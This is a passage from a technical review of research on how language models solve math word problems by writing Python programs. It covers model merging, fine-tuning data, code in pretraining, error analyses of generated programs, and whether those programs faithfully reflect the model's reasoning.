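*Unconstrained Model Merging for Enhanced LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence that training on written math can leave a model unable to answer in code. MetaMath-7B, a Llama 2 model trained on MetaMathQA, solved 64.9 percent of GSM8K when it reasoned in words but only 9.25 percent when it wrote programs. It also solved none of the 164 Python programming exercises in HumanEval.

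They then merged two complete 7-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-Math-RL and DeepSeek-Coder. Both started from the same original model, so their weight changes can be added just as adapters can. One merge used task arithmetic, which multiplies the changes by coefficients and adds them, and the other used TIES. A search tried many sets of coefficients and kept those that did best on a sample of math and programming problems. The table shows accuracy in percent.

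| Model | GSM8K in words | GSM8K by program | MATH in words | MATH by program | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-RL | 88.17 | 83.24 | 48.46 | 41.68 | 45.73 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 56.33 | 73.31 | 12.28 | 29.12 | 68.90 |
| Merged with TIES | 82.26 | 76.95 | 34.72 | 36.88 | 45.12 |
| Merged with task arithmetic | 86.20 | 81.65 | 45.36 | 6.54 | 50.00 |

The math model alone beat both merged models on the two test sets solved by writing programs, the tasks that need math and coding skills together. It already wrote programs well, so the coding model had little to add. Zhang, He and colleagues nevertheless conclude that merging gives a model new abilities beyond those of the original models combined.

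The model merged by task arithmetic solved 45.36 percent of the MATH problems in words but only 6.54 percent when the prompt asked for code, because it still reasoned in words. It kept almost all of its math skill and, judging by its 81.65 percent on GSM8K, could write Python. So a merged model can score among the best on one set and very poorly on another because it answers in the wrong form.

In a second experiment, they trained a single model to imitate the combined predictions of a math model and a coding model, a method that works even when the two have different designs. Three of the nine models trained this way beat both of their source models at solving GSM8K problems with programs, by three points or less. These models also received new training on math and code examples, so the gains can't be credited to merging alone.

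### The argument that merging cannot compose knowledge

Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge researchers to stop inventing ways to recycle LoRA adapters until they understand when recycling works. If one adapter is trained on the fact that Zint's spouse is Frosk, and another on the fact that Frosk lives in London, a model with both should be able to work out where Zint's spouse lives. But they argue that adding adapters together generally fails to combine the knowledge in them.

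Their proof uses a simplified network with one layer. A prompt such as "Zint, spouse" produces a pattern of activity φ inside the network, which the weights turn into an answer. The simplest correction that changes the answer from an old one to a new one is

ΔW = (new − old) φᵀ / ‖φ‖²

where "new" and "old" are vectors that stand for the two answers. The correction takes full effect when the network's activity equals φ and partial effect when it is merely similar. The prompt "Zint, spouse, residence" is partly similar to the prompt that each adapter was trained on, so both corrections take partial effect and the output is a blend of Frosk and London. Nothing passes Frosk on to the second adapter as the person to look up. Changing the coefficients changes the proportions of the blend but doesn't link the two facts.

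Chen, Hoang and colleagues tested whether six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters could answer two-step questions by combining facts from separate adapters, using real names and false facts. With one adapter for each fact, the models answered at most 8.8 percent of the questions correctly. Asking them to reason step by step did not solve the problem. But when the training data for both adapters also included worked two-step examples about invented people, accuracy rose to between 73.5 and 95.1 percent. Examples that used other relations, such as where someone studied, also helped a lot.

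The proof does not cover GSM-Hard, because pricing five bagels doesn't require the model to look up a fact in one adapter and use it to find a fact in the other. One adapter mostly affects how the model sets up the calculation, and the other mostly affects how it writes the calculation down. The base model also has a little of both skills already, and the PAL examples in the prompt show it how to combine them, much as the worked two-step examples did. Chen, Hoang and colleagues accept the *LoRA Soups* result but think it may not extend to harder tasks, since GSM-Hard changes only the numbers in familiar problems.

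Chen, Hoang and colleagues also tested harder problems. They trained one adapter on GSM-Symbolic and another on a version with one extra clause per problem, then merged them to solve problems with two extra clauses. With uniform merging, accuracy rose from 5 to 10 percent for a general model with 1.5 billion parameters, but fell from 47 to 24 percent for a math model of the same size and from 68 to 34 percent for a larger math model. The math models normally solve problems partly in Python, while the adapters were trained only on solutions in words. The researchers suggest that the adapters suppressed the use of code and so caused more calculation errors.

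They then trained new adapters on solutions with reusable Python code, and used a prompt that asked for code. Only one of the eight merged versions beat the unmodified model, scoring 20 percent against 18 percent. This test is less relevant to combining math with coding, because both adapters taught math, but it shows that merging can damage a skill the base model already had.

A more favorable theory comes from Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*. They combine the models' predictions instead of their weights. For a math model and a code model built on the same base, the probability of each next token is proportional to

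p_math × p_code / p_base

Where the code model agrees with the base model, their terms cancel and the math model alone determines the output. Kumar and colleagues prove that the combination works correctly if, at each point in the text, at most one of the specialized models differs from the base model.

A Python solution partly meets this condition. The choice of multiplication in `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` depends mostly on math, while the indentation and the `return` line depend on code. But both specialists would depart from the base model at the start of the answer, where the math model might begin an English sentence and the code model a function. Some of the merged and jointly trained models also failed at this point, by answering in words. The theory covers predictions, not added weights, so it can only suggest why merging adapters succeeds or fails.

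### Merging results from 2026

Recent work on merging math and code adapters mostly tests whether the merged model can still do each task separately. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) combines math, code and instruction-following adapters for Llama 2 and tests each skill on its own kind of task. In *Accordion* (2026), a merge of a math expert and a code expert scored about 2 points higher than the code expert on coding and almost the same as the math expert on math. These results are promising, but a model could pass both tests and still answer a word problem in English when asked for a program.

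Merging can also weaken skills the model already has. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, added four public adapters, for math, code, medicine and general language tasks, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Merging them at full strength lowered accuracy from 70.7 to 60.3 percent on GSM8K and from 62.8 to 44.5 percent on HumanEval. At half strength, the scores were 70.5 and 56.1 percent, respectively. None of the four adapters clearly improved GSM8K accuracy when used alone, and in a small search the best coefficient for the math adapter was −0.5, which subtracts the adapter. CAT cannot produce this coefficient because it limits coefficients to between 0 and 1.

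Aharon and colleagues also found that many public adapters are unsuitable for the model they are meant for. One adapter listed for Llama 3.1 was trained on Llama 3, and including it in a merge raised the loss on GSM8K from about 9 points to about 22. A merge may therefore fail because of a bad adapter rather than because the skills can't be combined.

CAT has done less well in later comparisons with more skills. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined three to six adapters for language and reasoning tasks on two small models. CAT averaged 0.497 to two decimal places the same as plain averaging, at 0.499 against 0.497 on a scale where 1 is a perfect score, while the paper's own method reached 0.774. That method trains on examples from all the earlier tasks whenever it adds a skill, so it uses much more data than CAT. The result still fits the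 limits reported by Prabhakar and colleagues, whose merges all did worse than joint training when they combined three adapters for different prompt formats.

Merging is most useful when examples of the combined task are hard to get. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, tested merging with 958 public adapters for Llama 3.1 on 62 tasks, with 100 examples of each task. Using the examples to choose merging coefficients was not consistently better than training a new adapter on them. Replacing the public adapters with ones containing random numbers gave similar results. Merging did transfer skills when the pool contained adapters closely related to the task, as the math and code adapters in *LoRA Soups* probably are.

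Examples of word problems solved in Python are easy to make because a model can write them itself, as in Saparkhan and colleagues' adapter experiment.

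## What fine-tuning data does to valid code and accuracy

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. Fine-tuning on thousands of word problems solved in Python could improve a model by making its programs run more often, by helping it set up problems better, or both. General programming exercises contain few word problems, so they should mostly improve the code. Comparing models fine-tuned on each kind of data shows roughly how much of the gain comes from valid programs.

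### General code and math written as code

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *CoinMath*. They used 26,000 math questions with solutions in code, the same questions with solutions in words, and 21,000 general Python tasks, some of them from the Code Alpaca exercises used for the code adapter in *LoRA Soups*. They trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, and CodeLlama-Python-7B, a code model.

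The models then wrote programs for the SVAMP, GSM8K, MATH and Arithmetic test sets. Arithmetic contains bare calculations such as 1000804 divided by −500402. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four sets.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, zero-shot | Llama, few-shot | CodeLlama, zero-shot | CodeLlama, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 54.8 | 7.5 | 42.0 |
| General code | 27.2 | 56.3 | 39.8 | 43.3 |
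| Math solved in code | 66.8 | 67.4 | 60.2 | 56.5 |
| Both | 58.2 | 65.7 | 58.6 | 55.6 |

Without fine-tuning, Llama solved almost no problems zero-shot but more than half when the prompt included a few solved examples. It already had most of the necessary skill but did not produce usable programs without those examples. General code training raised accuracy by 23 points zero-shot but by only 1.5 points when the prompt included examples, so a few examples could provide most of the same benefit.

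Fine-tuning on math problems solved in code raised Llama's few-shot accuracy by 12.6 points, probably mostly because the model got better at math. The gain was largest on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 50.0 to 71.6 percent. Fine-tuning on general code raised it only to 51.3 percent. Some of the 12.6 points could come from programs crashing less often, since examples in the prompt do not prevent every crash.

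Wei and colleagues explain the gain from general code in the same way. They define the valid-code rate as the share of a model's programs that execute. In their zero-shot tests, this rate rose a good deal after training on general code, though they show it only in a plot and don't give the figures in the text. Programs that run without giving an answer presumably count as valid.

Only a valid program can produce a correct answer, so accuracy sets a lower limit on the share of valid programs. With examples in the prompt, at least 54.8 percent of the untuned Llama's programs must have been valid, averaged over the four sets. After general code training, Llama solved 35.0 percent of the Arithmetic problems zero-shot and 74.7 percent with examples. A division problem leaves little to misread, so most of this 40-point gap probably came from zero-shot programs that failed to run or print a result.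 General code training therefore taught the model only part of what it needed to produce usable answers.

Training on both datasets gave worse results than training on math code alone. Wei and colleagues conclude that unrelated code distracts the model and weakens its mathematical reasoning, but the few-shot scores suggest that the general tasks disrupted the form of the answers more than the math. When the prompt contained examples, Llama's deficit shrank from 8.6 points to 1.7. The two versions then tied at 71.6 percent on GSM8K, and the one trained on both datasets was slightly ahead on MATH. Perhaps the model had learned from the general tasks to define a function and stop, without running it on the numbers in the question. Su and colleagues' jointly trained adapter had a similar weakness.

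### The same questions solved in words

With the text solutions, Wei and colleagues could keep the questions fixed and change only the form of the answer. A model trained on these solutions answered in words, and the others wrote programs. These are the zero-shot results for Llama, in percent.

| Solutions in the training data | Arithmetic | SVAMP | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
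| Words | 38.7 | 62.2 | 54.6 | 20.6 | 44.0 |
| Code | 80.3 | 80.9 | 73.8 | 32.1 | 66.8 |
| Both | 80.3 | 81.1 | 76.0 | 34.4 | 67.9 |

The gap is widest on Arithmetic, where the problems are almost entirely calculation, which the interpreter handles. Adding text to the code solutions raised Llama's score by about one point and lowered CodeLlama's by 1.6 points. GPT-4 wrote the code solutions, while people and Llama models wrote the text ones, so the code solutions may also be of higher quality.

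*Design of Chain-of-Thought in Math Problem Solving* (Jie, Luong and colleagues, 2023) avoided most of this problem by producing both kinds of solution in the same way. GPT-3.5 wrote a solution to each training question, and the researchers kept it if the answer was right. They repeated this three to five times, then wrote the remaining solutions by hand. They fine-tuned Galactica, a Meta model trained on scientific text and code, on these solutions. On GSM8K, the version with 6.7 billion parameters scored 41.0 percent with solutions in words and 57.1 percent with solutions in Python, and the 30-billion version scored 57.4 and 68.3 percent. Programs had a clear advantage even when both kinds of solution came from the same source, though a smaller one in the larger model.

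The programming language also affected accuracy. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 62.6 percent on GSM8K with similar programs in Wolfram Language, which is designed for mathematics, almost six points lower than with Python. The model had probably seen far more Python before fine-tuning, but Jie and colleagues do not report how many programs failed in either language.

### Comments, names and reusable functions

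Wei and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the code solutions in different styles, and fine-tuned four models on each version. Solutions with short comments did better than solutions with none, but line-by-line comments gave no further improvement overall. Descriptive variable names beat short, meaningless ones by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, a much smaller effect than the 13 points Gao and colleagues found when they changed the names in a prompt. Solutions written for one specific problem, with its numbers fixed in the code, beat reusable functions by four to six points.

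Llama averaged 68.4 percent after training on solutions with short comments and only 34.0 percent after training on the same code without comments. Wei and colleagues suggest that general models need comments to grasp the math behind the code. Yet Gemma-2-2B, also a general model and much smaller, lost only about two points. A drop of 34 points in one model out of four looks more like a failure to write usable programs than a failure to grasp the math. Valid-code rates for the style tests would help settle this, but the paper reports them only for the comparison of general and math code.

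Wei and colleagues trained the final CoinMath models on 73,000 questions, each with three versions of its solution, one with short comments, one with descriptive names and one with fixed numbers. Llama reached 69.2 percent accuracy, compared with 66.2 after training on the original mixture of code and text solutions, and CodeLlama reached 62.4, compared with 53.6. In these tests a model answered in words if its program gave no result, so invalid code lowered its accuracy less than before.

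Llama scored 61.1 percent after training on the three opposite styles. Nearly all of the gap between these and the recommended styles comes from Arithmetic, where Llama scored 77.0 percent with the recommended styles and 48.3 with the opposite ones. On the other three sets together, it averaged 66.6 percent with the recommended styles and 65.3 with the opposite ones. CodeLlama's averages on those sets differed more, at 56.3 and 52.5 percent. Style therefore had a small effect on Llama's word problems and a moderate one on CodeLlama's.

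Jie and colleagues had found much the same a year earlier. Their 30-billion-parameter model solved 65.8 percent of GSM8K after training on programs with variable names like `v1` and no comments. Tying the code to the word problem raised accuracy by about three points, to 68.3 percent with descriptive names and 68.7 percent with names like `v1` plus comments.

### How complicated the training programs should be

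The advantage of simple, specific solutions fits a study of program complexity by Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Program-of-Thoughts Work for Reasoning?* They scored each program by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1:

complexity = structure × logic

The structure score depends on the program's syntax tree, the branching diagram that a computer builds when it reads the code. It rises with the number of elements in the tree, the number of different types and the depth of nesting, all measured relative to the other programs in the collection. The logic score is

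logic = sigmoid(D × V), where D = (n₁/2) × (N₂/n₂) and V = E − N + 2

Here n₁ is the number of different operators, N₂ is the total number of operands (the values and names that operators act on), and n₂ is the number of different operands. V is the number of independent paths through the program, calculated from the E connections and N points in its flow diagram. The sigmoid function maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

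The bagel program from Gao and colleagues' prompt has four operators, if `print` counts as one, and uses 13 operands, eight of them different. So D is 2 × 13/8, or 3.25, and V is 1 because the program has no branches or loops. Even this simple program gets a logic score of about 0.96, and no program can score above 1, so the logic score hardly distinguishes one program from another. In practice, the combined score must mostly measure size and nesting.

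Bi and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 61,000 new problems with code solutions, then split them into groups of low, medium and high complexity. They trained LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters on 1,700 examples from one group at a time. Models trained on the medium group were the most accurate on four sets of word problems, although the differences nearly vanished in the largest models. The low group was mostly plain text with little programming, so its weak results may reflect a lack of code more than a lack of complexity.

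A higher share of valid programs probably explains some of the medium group's lead. In a test of the 7-billion-parameter models on 2,000 problems, the one trained on medium complexity wrote the most valid programs. Of its outputs, 17.8 percent were valid programs of low complexity, 61.1 percent medium and 9.3 percent high, and it got 53.4, 46.1 and 47.3 percent of these right, respectively. The other 11.8 percent were invalid. Its accuracy was about 48 percent on valid programs and 42 percent overall. If the invalid programs had run and been right as often as the others, accuracy would have risen by less than six points. The model produced far more valid programs with wrong answers than invalid programs.

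### Starting from a code model

A fine-tuned model's accuracy also depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning. In *MathCoder*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned both Llama-2 and its code-trained version, CodeLlama, on the same 80,000 solutions. Each solution alternates between words, code and the code's output, as in tool-integrated reasoning. Across five test sets, CodeLlama averaged 4.1 points higher than Llama-2 at 7 billion parameters and 3.0 points higher at 13 billion. The gain was larger on MATH (six to seven points) than on GSM8K (3.6 and 1.5 points). GSM8K's grade-school problems need only short programs, so extra coding skill probably helps less there.

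A larger general model can make up for weaker coding. After fine-tuning, Llama-2-70B averaged 73.1 percent and CodeLlama-34B 70.2, although CodeLlama-34B was much better at coding beforehand. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model reasons better in words and learns the coding skill it lacks from the training data. Most of its lead comes from SimulEq, a set of simultaneous-equation problems, where it scored 77.0 percent and CodeLlama-34B 65.8. The two models were level on MATH.

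Wang and colleagues also tested whether training can replace the interpreter. They fine-tuned CodeLlama-34B on tens of thousands of worked solutions, training it both to write code and to predict the code's output. The model averaged 35.1 percent when it relied on its own predictions and 69.1 percent with a real interpreter. When training did not require it to predict the outputs, the average rose slightly, to 70.2 percent. Fine-tuning taught the model to write programs for these problems but not to predict their outputs reliably.

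### Code in the original training data

The conflicting evidence concerns pretraining, the much longer training on general text that comes before fine-tuning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports that code training improves math both with and without Python, but two of its runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter model gave a more divided result. One run used 400 billion tokens of general text followed by 150 billion tokens of math, and the other mixed 400 billion tokens of code with 150 billion tokens of math.

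| Pretraining data | GSM8K in words | GSM8K in Python | MATH in words | MATH in Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text, then math | 19.1 | 14.3 | 14.4 | 6.7 |
| Code mixed with math | 17.6 | 19.7 | 12.1 | 13.5 |

When the fine-tuning mixture included code, the model did better at solving problems in Python and slightly worse at solving them in words. The runs also differed in whether the math data came last, which may explain part of the decline on solutions in words.

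Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, found a larger loss. They trained some models from scratch on a 10-trillion-token collection and others on the same collection with its standalone code replaced by more of the remaining data. The removed programs had no comments or explanations, and material that mixes code with ordinary language stayed in. In relative terms, including the standalone code lowered math scores by 14 percent on average and by 23 percent on MATH, but changed GSM8K scores by only 0.4 percent.

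Because the training budget was fixed, the model trained without standalone code also saw more math, so code may have lowered the scores only by taking the place of more useful data. The harm to hard math is also less consistent than the averages suggest. In each of four smaller models, removing the code raised scores on a 500-problem sample of MATH by 2.8 to 7.4 points but lowered scores on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. In the main model, one of the largest gains from removing code had been on OlympiadBench.

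Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier studies credited code with benefits that came from mixtures of code, text and math. To test this, they replaced part of the math data with samples with a clear step-by-step structure, keeping the total amount of math the same. They found these samples with a simple classifier trained to tell code from ordinary web text. Math scores rose by 17.6 percent on average, although GSM8K scores fell by 6.3 percent, perhaps because grade-school problems need less explicit structure. The benefit of comments in fine-tuning data fits this argument, since a commented program also mixes code and language.

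Zhao and colleagues' results do not carry over directly to models that answer by writing programs. Standalone code made little difference to GSM8K scores, but without it a 5-billion-parameter model's score on the HumanEval programming exercises fell from 48.8 to 25.0 percent. Such a model would probably produce more invalid code when answering math problems with programs, but they do not report math scores for answers in that form. The runs in *DeepSeekMath* suggest that code in pretraining helps most when models answer this way.

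## What inspection of the generated programs shows

Researchers who read the generated programs found that most wrong answers come from programs that run without errors but calculate the wrong thing. They also found programs that reach the right answer with hardly any intermediate steps.

### Wrong answers from programs that run

In *OpenMathInstruct-1*, Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024) sorted the wrong answers of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model they had fine-tuned on 512,000 worked solutions. The model could answer in words alone or mix words with code. On 1,000 problems from MATH, it used code for 722 and got 395 of those wrong.

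| What went wrong | Wrong answers | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 292 | 73.9 |
| Program crashed | 78 | 19.7 |
| Program ran out of time | 15 | 3.8 |
| Model reached the limit on running code | 10 | 2.5 |

The 103 failures in the last three rows are 14 percent of the 722 answers with code. If those programs had run and been right as often as the rest, accuracy on all 1,000 problems would have risen from 41.6 to about 47 percent. The table may leave out some crashed programs, because the model could keep writing after a crash and still reach the right answer.

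The type of failure does not always indicate its cause. One problem gives a triangle's area as 600 square feet and its base as 30 feet, and asks for the height. The model's program set up the right equation and passed it to an equation solver. The solver returned a list, but the program tried to look up the height in it by name, so Python stopped with an error. The model then answered 20, although the height is 40. A small repair to the code would have produced the correct answer.

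In another case, the model's first program contained the wrong equations for a geometry problem. The solver found no solution, and the model wrote the same code again until it reached the limit of six attempts. Toshniwal and colleagues count this as an execution problem, but better Python would not have helped because the equations were wrong.

A program can also time out even when its math is correct. In one problem, the task is to find term 2006 of a sequence that starts with 2 and 3, where each later term is the previous term divided by the one before it. The model's function followed this definition, but it recalculated all the earlier terms each time it needed one, and the number of steps would have had more than 400 digits. After the timeout, the model answered 1/5. The sequence repeats every six terms, so the correct answer is 3.

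Crashes are rarer on easier problems. In *How Do Humans Write Code?*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) found that their fine-tuned models' programs hardly ever crashed on GSM8K and SVAMP, so nearly all the wrong answers there were reasoning errors.

### Problems that a model solves in words but not in code

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning*, compared the two methods' mistakes on 100 GSM8K problems where ChatGPT's written answer and its program disagreed. They chose 50 that only the written answer got right and 50 that only the program got right, then sorted the errors into five categories. The table gives one of their examples for each of the four main categories. The fifth covers everything else, such as ambiguous questions.

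| Category | Example | Method that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating exactly | Repaving 490 meters at $194 a meter costs $95,060, but the model wrote $94,860. | Words |
| Breaking the problem into parts | Eight homes each need one $5 pack of cloths. The model bought 40 packs. | Words |
| Working forward or backward as needed | Seth is twice as old as Brooke, and in two years their ages will add up to 28. Seth is 16, but the program gave 14. | Program |
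| Understanding the question | Two pairs of heels together cost $5 less than a pair of boots. The program made the boots cheaper. | Program |

The program about the boots misreads the problem. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, and the question asks for the price of the boots:

```python
heels1 = 33
heels2 = 2 * heels1
heels_total = heels1 + heels2
boots = heels_total - 5
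```

The program gives $94, but the correct answer is $104, because the heels cost $99 together and that is $5 less than the boots. The question contains the words "five dollars less", and the program subtracts five. In its written answer, the same model first restated this as the boots costing $5 more than the heels, and then added. A written solution can include such a restatement, while a program in the usual style goes straight from the quantities to the calculation.

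In the problem about cloths, the model's written solution multiplied eight homes by the $5 price, treated the result as 40 packs, and multiplied by $5 again. The program stored the price as `cloths_cost` and used it once.

Li and colleagues define a code translation error as a case where a model solves a problem in words but gets it wrong with a program. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 made these errors on 11.3 percent of problems and GPT-4 Turbo on 4.6 percent. They also tested MAmmoTH-Coder, a model fine-tuned on math solutions in both words and code. Averaged over five problem sets, its rate of these errors was 8.3 percent at 7 billion parameters, 8.2 percent at 13 billion and 8.7 percent at 34 billion. Li and colleagues conclude that increasing model size does not fix these errors, and suggest that they occur because training data contains far more ordinary text than code.

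These rates need a baseline, because a model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next using the same method. Zhao and colleagues' results provide one for ChatGPT on GSM8K. The model solved about 10.2 percent of the problems in words but not with a program. When it answered in words twice, with slightly more randomness the second time, it solved about 9.1 percent on the first attempt but not the second. Much of what looks like code translation error could therefore be ordinary inconsistency, at least in that model. Errors like the one about the boots are real, but reading the programs is the only way to tell how many there are.

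Programs also solve many problems that a model gets wrong in words. The smallest MAmmoTH-Coder solved 44.5 percent of GSM8K in words and 58.9 percent with programs. If code translation errors account for 11.3 points, the problems that the programs solved and the written answers missed make up about 26 percent of the test set.

Li and colleagues reduced code translation errors by training the model to write a full solution in words before the program. For part of the training, they hid most of the question from the model while it wrote the code, so it had to rely on its written solution. These changes and a final stage of reinforcement learning cut the smallest MAmmoTH-Coder's rate of such errors from 8.3 to 4.0 percent and raised its average accuracy on eight problem sets from 59.8 to 66.3 percent.

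The method depends on good written reasoning. It lowered the accuracy of programs from 34.7 to 31.8 percent on a set of Chinese word problems, of which the model solved only 14.1 percent by reasoning in words. For a Mistral model that solved 28.4 percent in words, it raised accuracy from 36.4 to 40.4 percent.

### Letting a model choose between the two answers

Because the two methods fail on different problems, Zhao and colleagues had the model answer each question both ways. If the answers differed, the model received both solutions and chose one. In most experiments it saw the program's code but not its output. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in percent. The last column is the score the model would have reached if it had always chosen a correct answer when there was one.

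| Model | Chain of thought | PAL | Model chooses | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.4 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 81.5 |
| ChatGPT | 80.8 | 79.2 | 82.6 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 95.6 | 97.1 |

Choosing between the two methods' answers raised accuracy over the better single method by 3.2 points for Codex, 1.8 for ChatGPT and 1.0 for GPT-4. GPT-4's gain was only about 13 problems. ChatGPT was not good at judging its own answers. When exactly one was right, it picked that one 60.4 percent of the time, while always choosing the written answer would have been right about 54 percent of the time.

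The order of the two solutions also affected the choice. Codex picked the written solution 71.9 percent of the time when it came first and 17.3 percent when it came second. With the written solution first, Codex scored 69.9 percent, worse than PAL alone. The table uses the better order for each model, so the gains may be somewhat overstated if Zhao and colleagues picked the order after seeing the scores.

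Accuracy did not improve when ChatGPT chose between two written solutions instead of one written solution and one program. When GPT-4, a stronger judge, chose between ChatGPT's written answers and Codex's programs, accuracy reached 84.4 percent, compared with 80.8 percent for ChatGPT's written answers alone. GPT-4 picked the right one in 84.8 percent of the cases where only one was right.

### How programs reach their answers

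Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, studied how generated programs work, regardless of whether their answers were right. They had five models write programs for ASDiv, a set of grade-school problems, leaving out the simplest problems and keeping those that need ideas such as the greatest common divisor or a system of equations. They repaired missing imports and programs whose whole body was wrongly indented, then discarded programs that still did not parse.

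The table groups the programs into six classes. The first three are called grounded, because the program uses a suitable mathematical idea, and the last three ungrounded. Most of the examples show how a program in that class might find the least common multiple of 4 and 6, which is 12.

| Class | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Library call | Calls an existing function for the idea | `math.lcm(4, 6)` |
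| Basic operations | Uses plain arithmetic because the problem needs nothing more | The bagel program |
| From scratch | Rebuilds what a library function does | Its own function for the least common multiple |
| Brute force | Tries possible answers one by one | Tests 1, 2, 3 and so on until both numbers divide it |
| Disorganized | Mixes steps that do not fit together | Defines variables and never uses them |
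| No working | Returns a result without calculating it | `return 12` |

Two of the researchers labeled 300 randomly chosen programs by hand. They disagreed too often when labeling whole programs, so they labeled each line and used a fixed rule to assign each program a class based on its line labels. On 50 programs that both labeled, they agreed on 93 percent of the lines and on the class of every program.

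They then used 210 of the programs to train a decision tree, a classifier that applies a short series of yes-or-no tests. It uses only the structure of the code, such as the number of function calls, imports, loops and unused variables. On the remaining 90 programs, its classifications matched the human labels 81 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which read the programs and classified them, matched the labels 73 percent of the time. The difference is about seven programs, so it is weak evidence that the decision tree is more accurate.

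Al-Khalili and colleagues used the decision tree to classify the remaining programs. The table shows the percentage that were ungrounded and the percentage accuracy for three of the classes.

| Model | Ungrounded programs | Accuracy, library call | Accuracy, brute force | Accuracy, no working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 | 35.7 | 53.7 | 57.5 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 29 | 48.0 | 47.6 | 61.5 |
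| GPT-4 | 26 | 86.0 | 68.4 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14 | 90.5 | 77.7 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 91.5 | 100 | 100 |

The shares are approximate because the decision tree recognized only about one in six of the disorganized programs and mislabeled others as disorganized. The researchers checked 16 GPT-4o-mini programs that the tree had labeled disorganized and found that 14 belonged in other classes, nine of them in the grounded class. Such errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Llama and Qwen.

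GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini were more accurate when they called a library function than when they used brute force or showed no working. Llama was less accurate with library functions than with either alternative, and StarCoder2 was most accurate when it showed no working. The researchers read 20 of Llama's and StarCoder2's library programs to find out why so many failed, and 18 called a function for the wrong mathematical concept. Llama made similar mistakes in functions it wrote itself, such as computing the greatest common divisor when the question needed the least common multiple.

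The models chose which kind of program to write, so we cannot conclude from the accuracy figures that one kind works better than another. A model may return an answer without working mainly on problems that are easy enough to solve that way. Qwen's scores of 100 percent are also weak evidence, since they come from very few programs.

On 500 problems from the harder MATH dataset, the share of library programs fell by about half for GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 and StarCoder2, while the shares of programs that used brute force or showed no working roughly doubled. GPT-4o-mini often wrote its solution as comments and then returned the result, whereas StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5 often returned an answer straight away. StarCoder2 wrote 60 programs with bugs, compared with 40 for Qwen2.5 and 5 for GPT-4o-mini. Of StarCoder2's 60, 23 failed because of undefined names, which were also a common fault on GSM-Symbolic,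 and another 15 called library functions that do not exist, such as `log3`.

### Whether brute force is a fault

Al-Khalili and colleagues treat brute force as a shortcut that makes a program harder to trust. For many word problems that seems too strict. The question about Seth and Brooke, which ChatGPT's program got wrong, has a simple solution by search:

```python
for brooke in range(1, 100):
    seth = 2 * brooke
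    if (brooke + 2) + (seth + 2) == 28:
        print(seth)
```

This program prints 16. Each line restates a fact from the question, and a reader can check it without algebra. The program involves no backward reasoning, which is where ChatGPT's version went wrong.

The brute-force search fails if the answer lies outside the values it tries. If the ages added up to 29, no whole number would fit and the program would print nothing. With the seven-digit numbers of GSM-Hard, a limit of 100 would often be too low, and a much higher limit could cause a timeout. In such cases brute force is a fault, which a test with other numbers would reveal.

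Competition problems are different because a search often cannot cover every possibility. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) includes a problem about pairs of whole numbers with no upper limit, and the model's program tries values only up to 5,000. The search cannot show that this is far enough, so a separate argument is needed. The paper still treats searching a large set of possibilities as one of four normal purposes of code, along with looking for patterns in small cases, calculating exactly, and checking an answer the model has already reached.

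In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) argue that models with Python replace derivations with trial and error, and that a correct answer can hide this. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on competition problems for which Python is useful but not enough. Access to Python raised average accuracy from 37.8 to 43.3 percent. But when GPT-5 compared solutions that reached correct answers with and without Python, it preferred the one written without Python 52.4 percent of the time.

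The evidence that using Python worsens reasoning is mixed. Python raised accuracy most for o4-mini, by 19.3 points, and Claude Opus 4, by 12.5 points, and the judge preferred both models' solutions when they were written with Python. The average share of reference-solution steps missing from an answer rose from 46.2 to 48.8 percent with Python, but this measure penalizes any solution that takes a different route, including a complete and correct search.

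Whether brute force is acceptable therefore depends on the task. Searching only some cases leaves a gap in a proof, which has to cover all of them. But a word problem requires only a number, so a search that covers every possible answer is as good as a formula.

### Whether a program records the model's reasoning

Researchers often argue that a program is a more faithful account of reasoning than a written solution, because the answer comes from running it. *Logic-LM* (2023), which has a model translate logic puzzles for an automatic solver, describes the reasoning as "guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct". For PAL, this is true in the sense that the answer follows from the code, but the code may not show how the model arrived at the answer.

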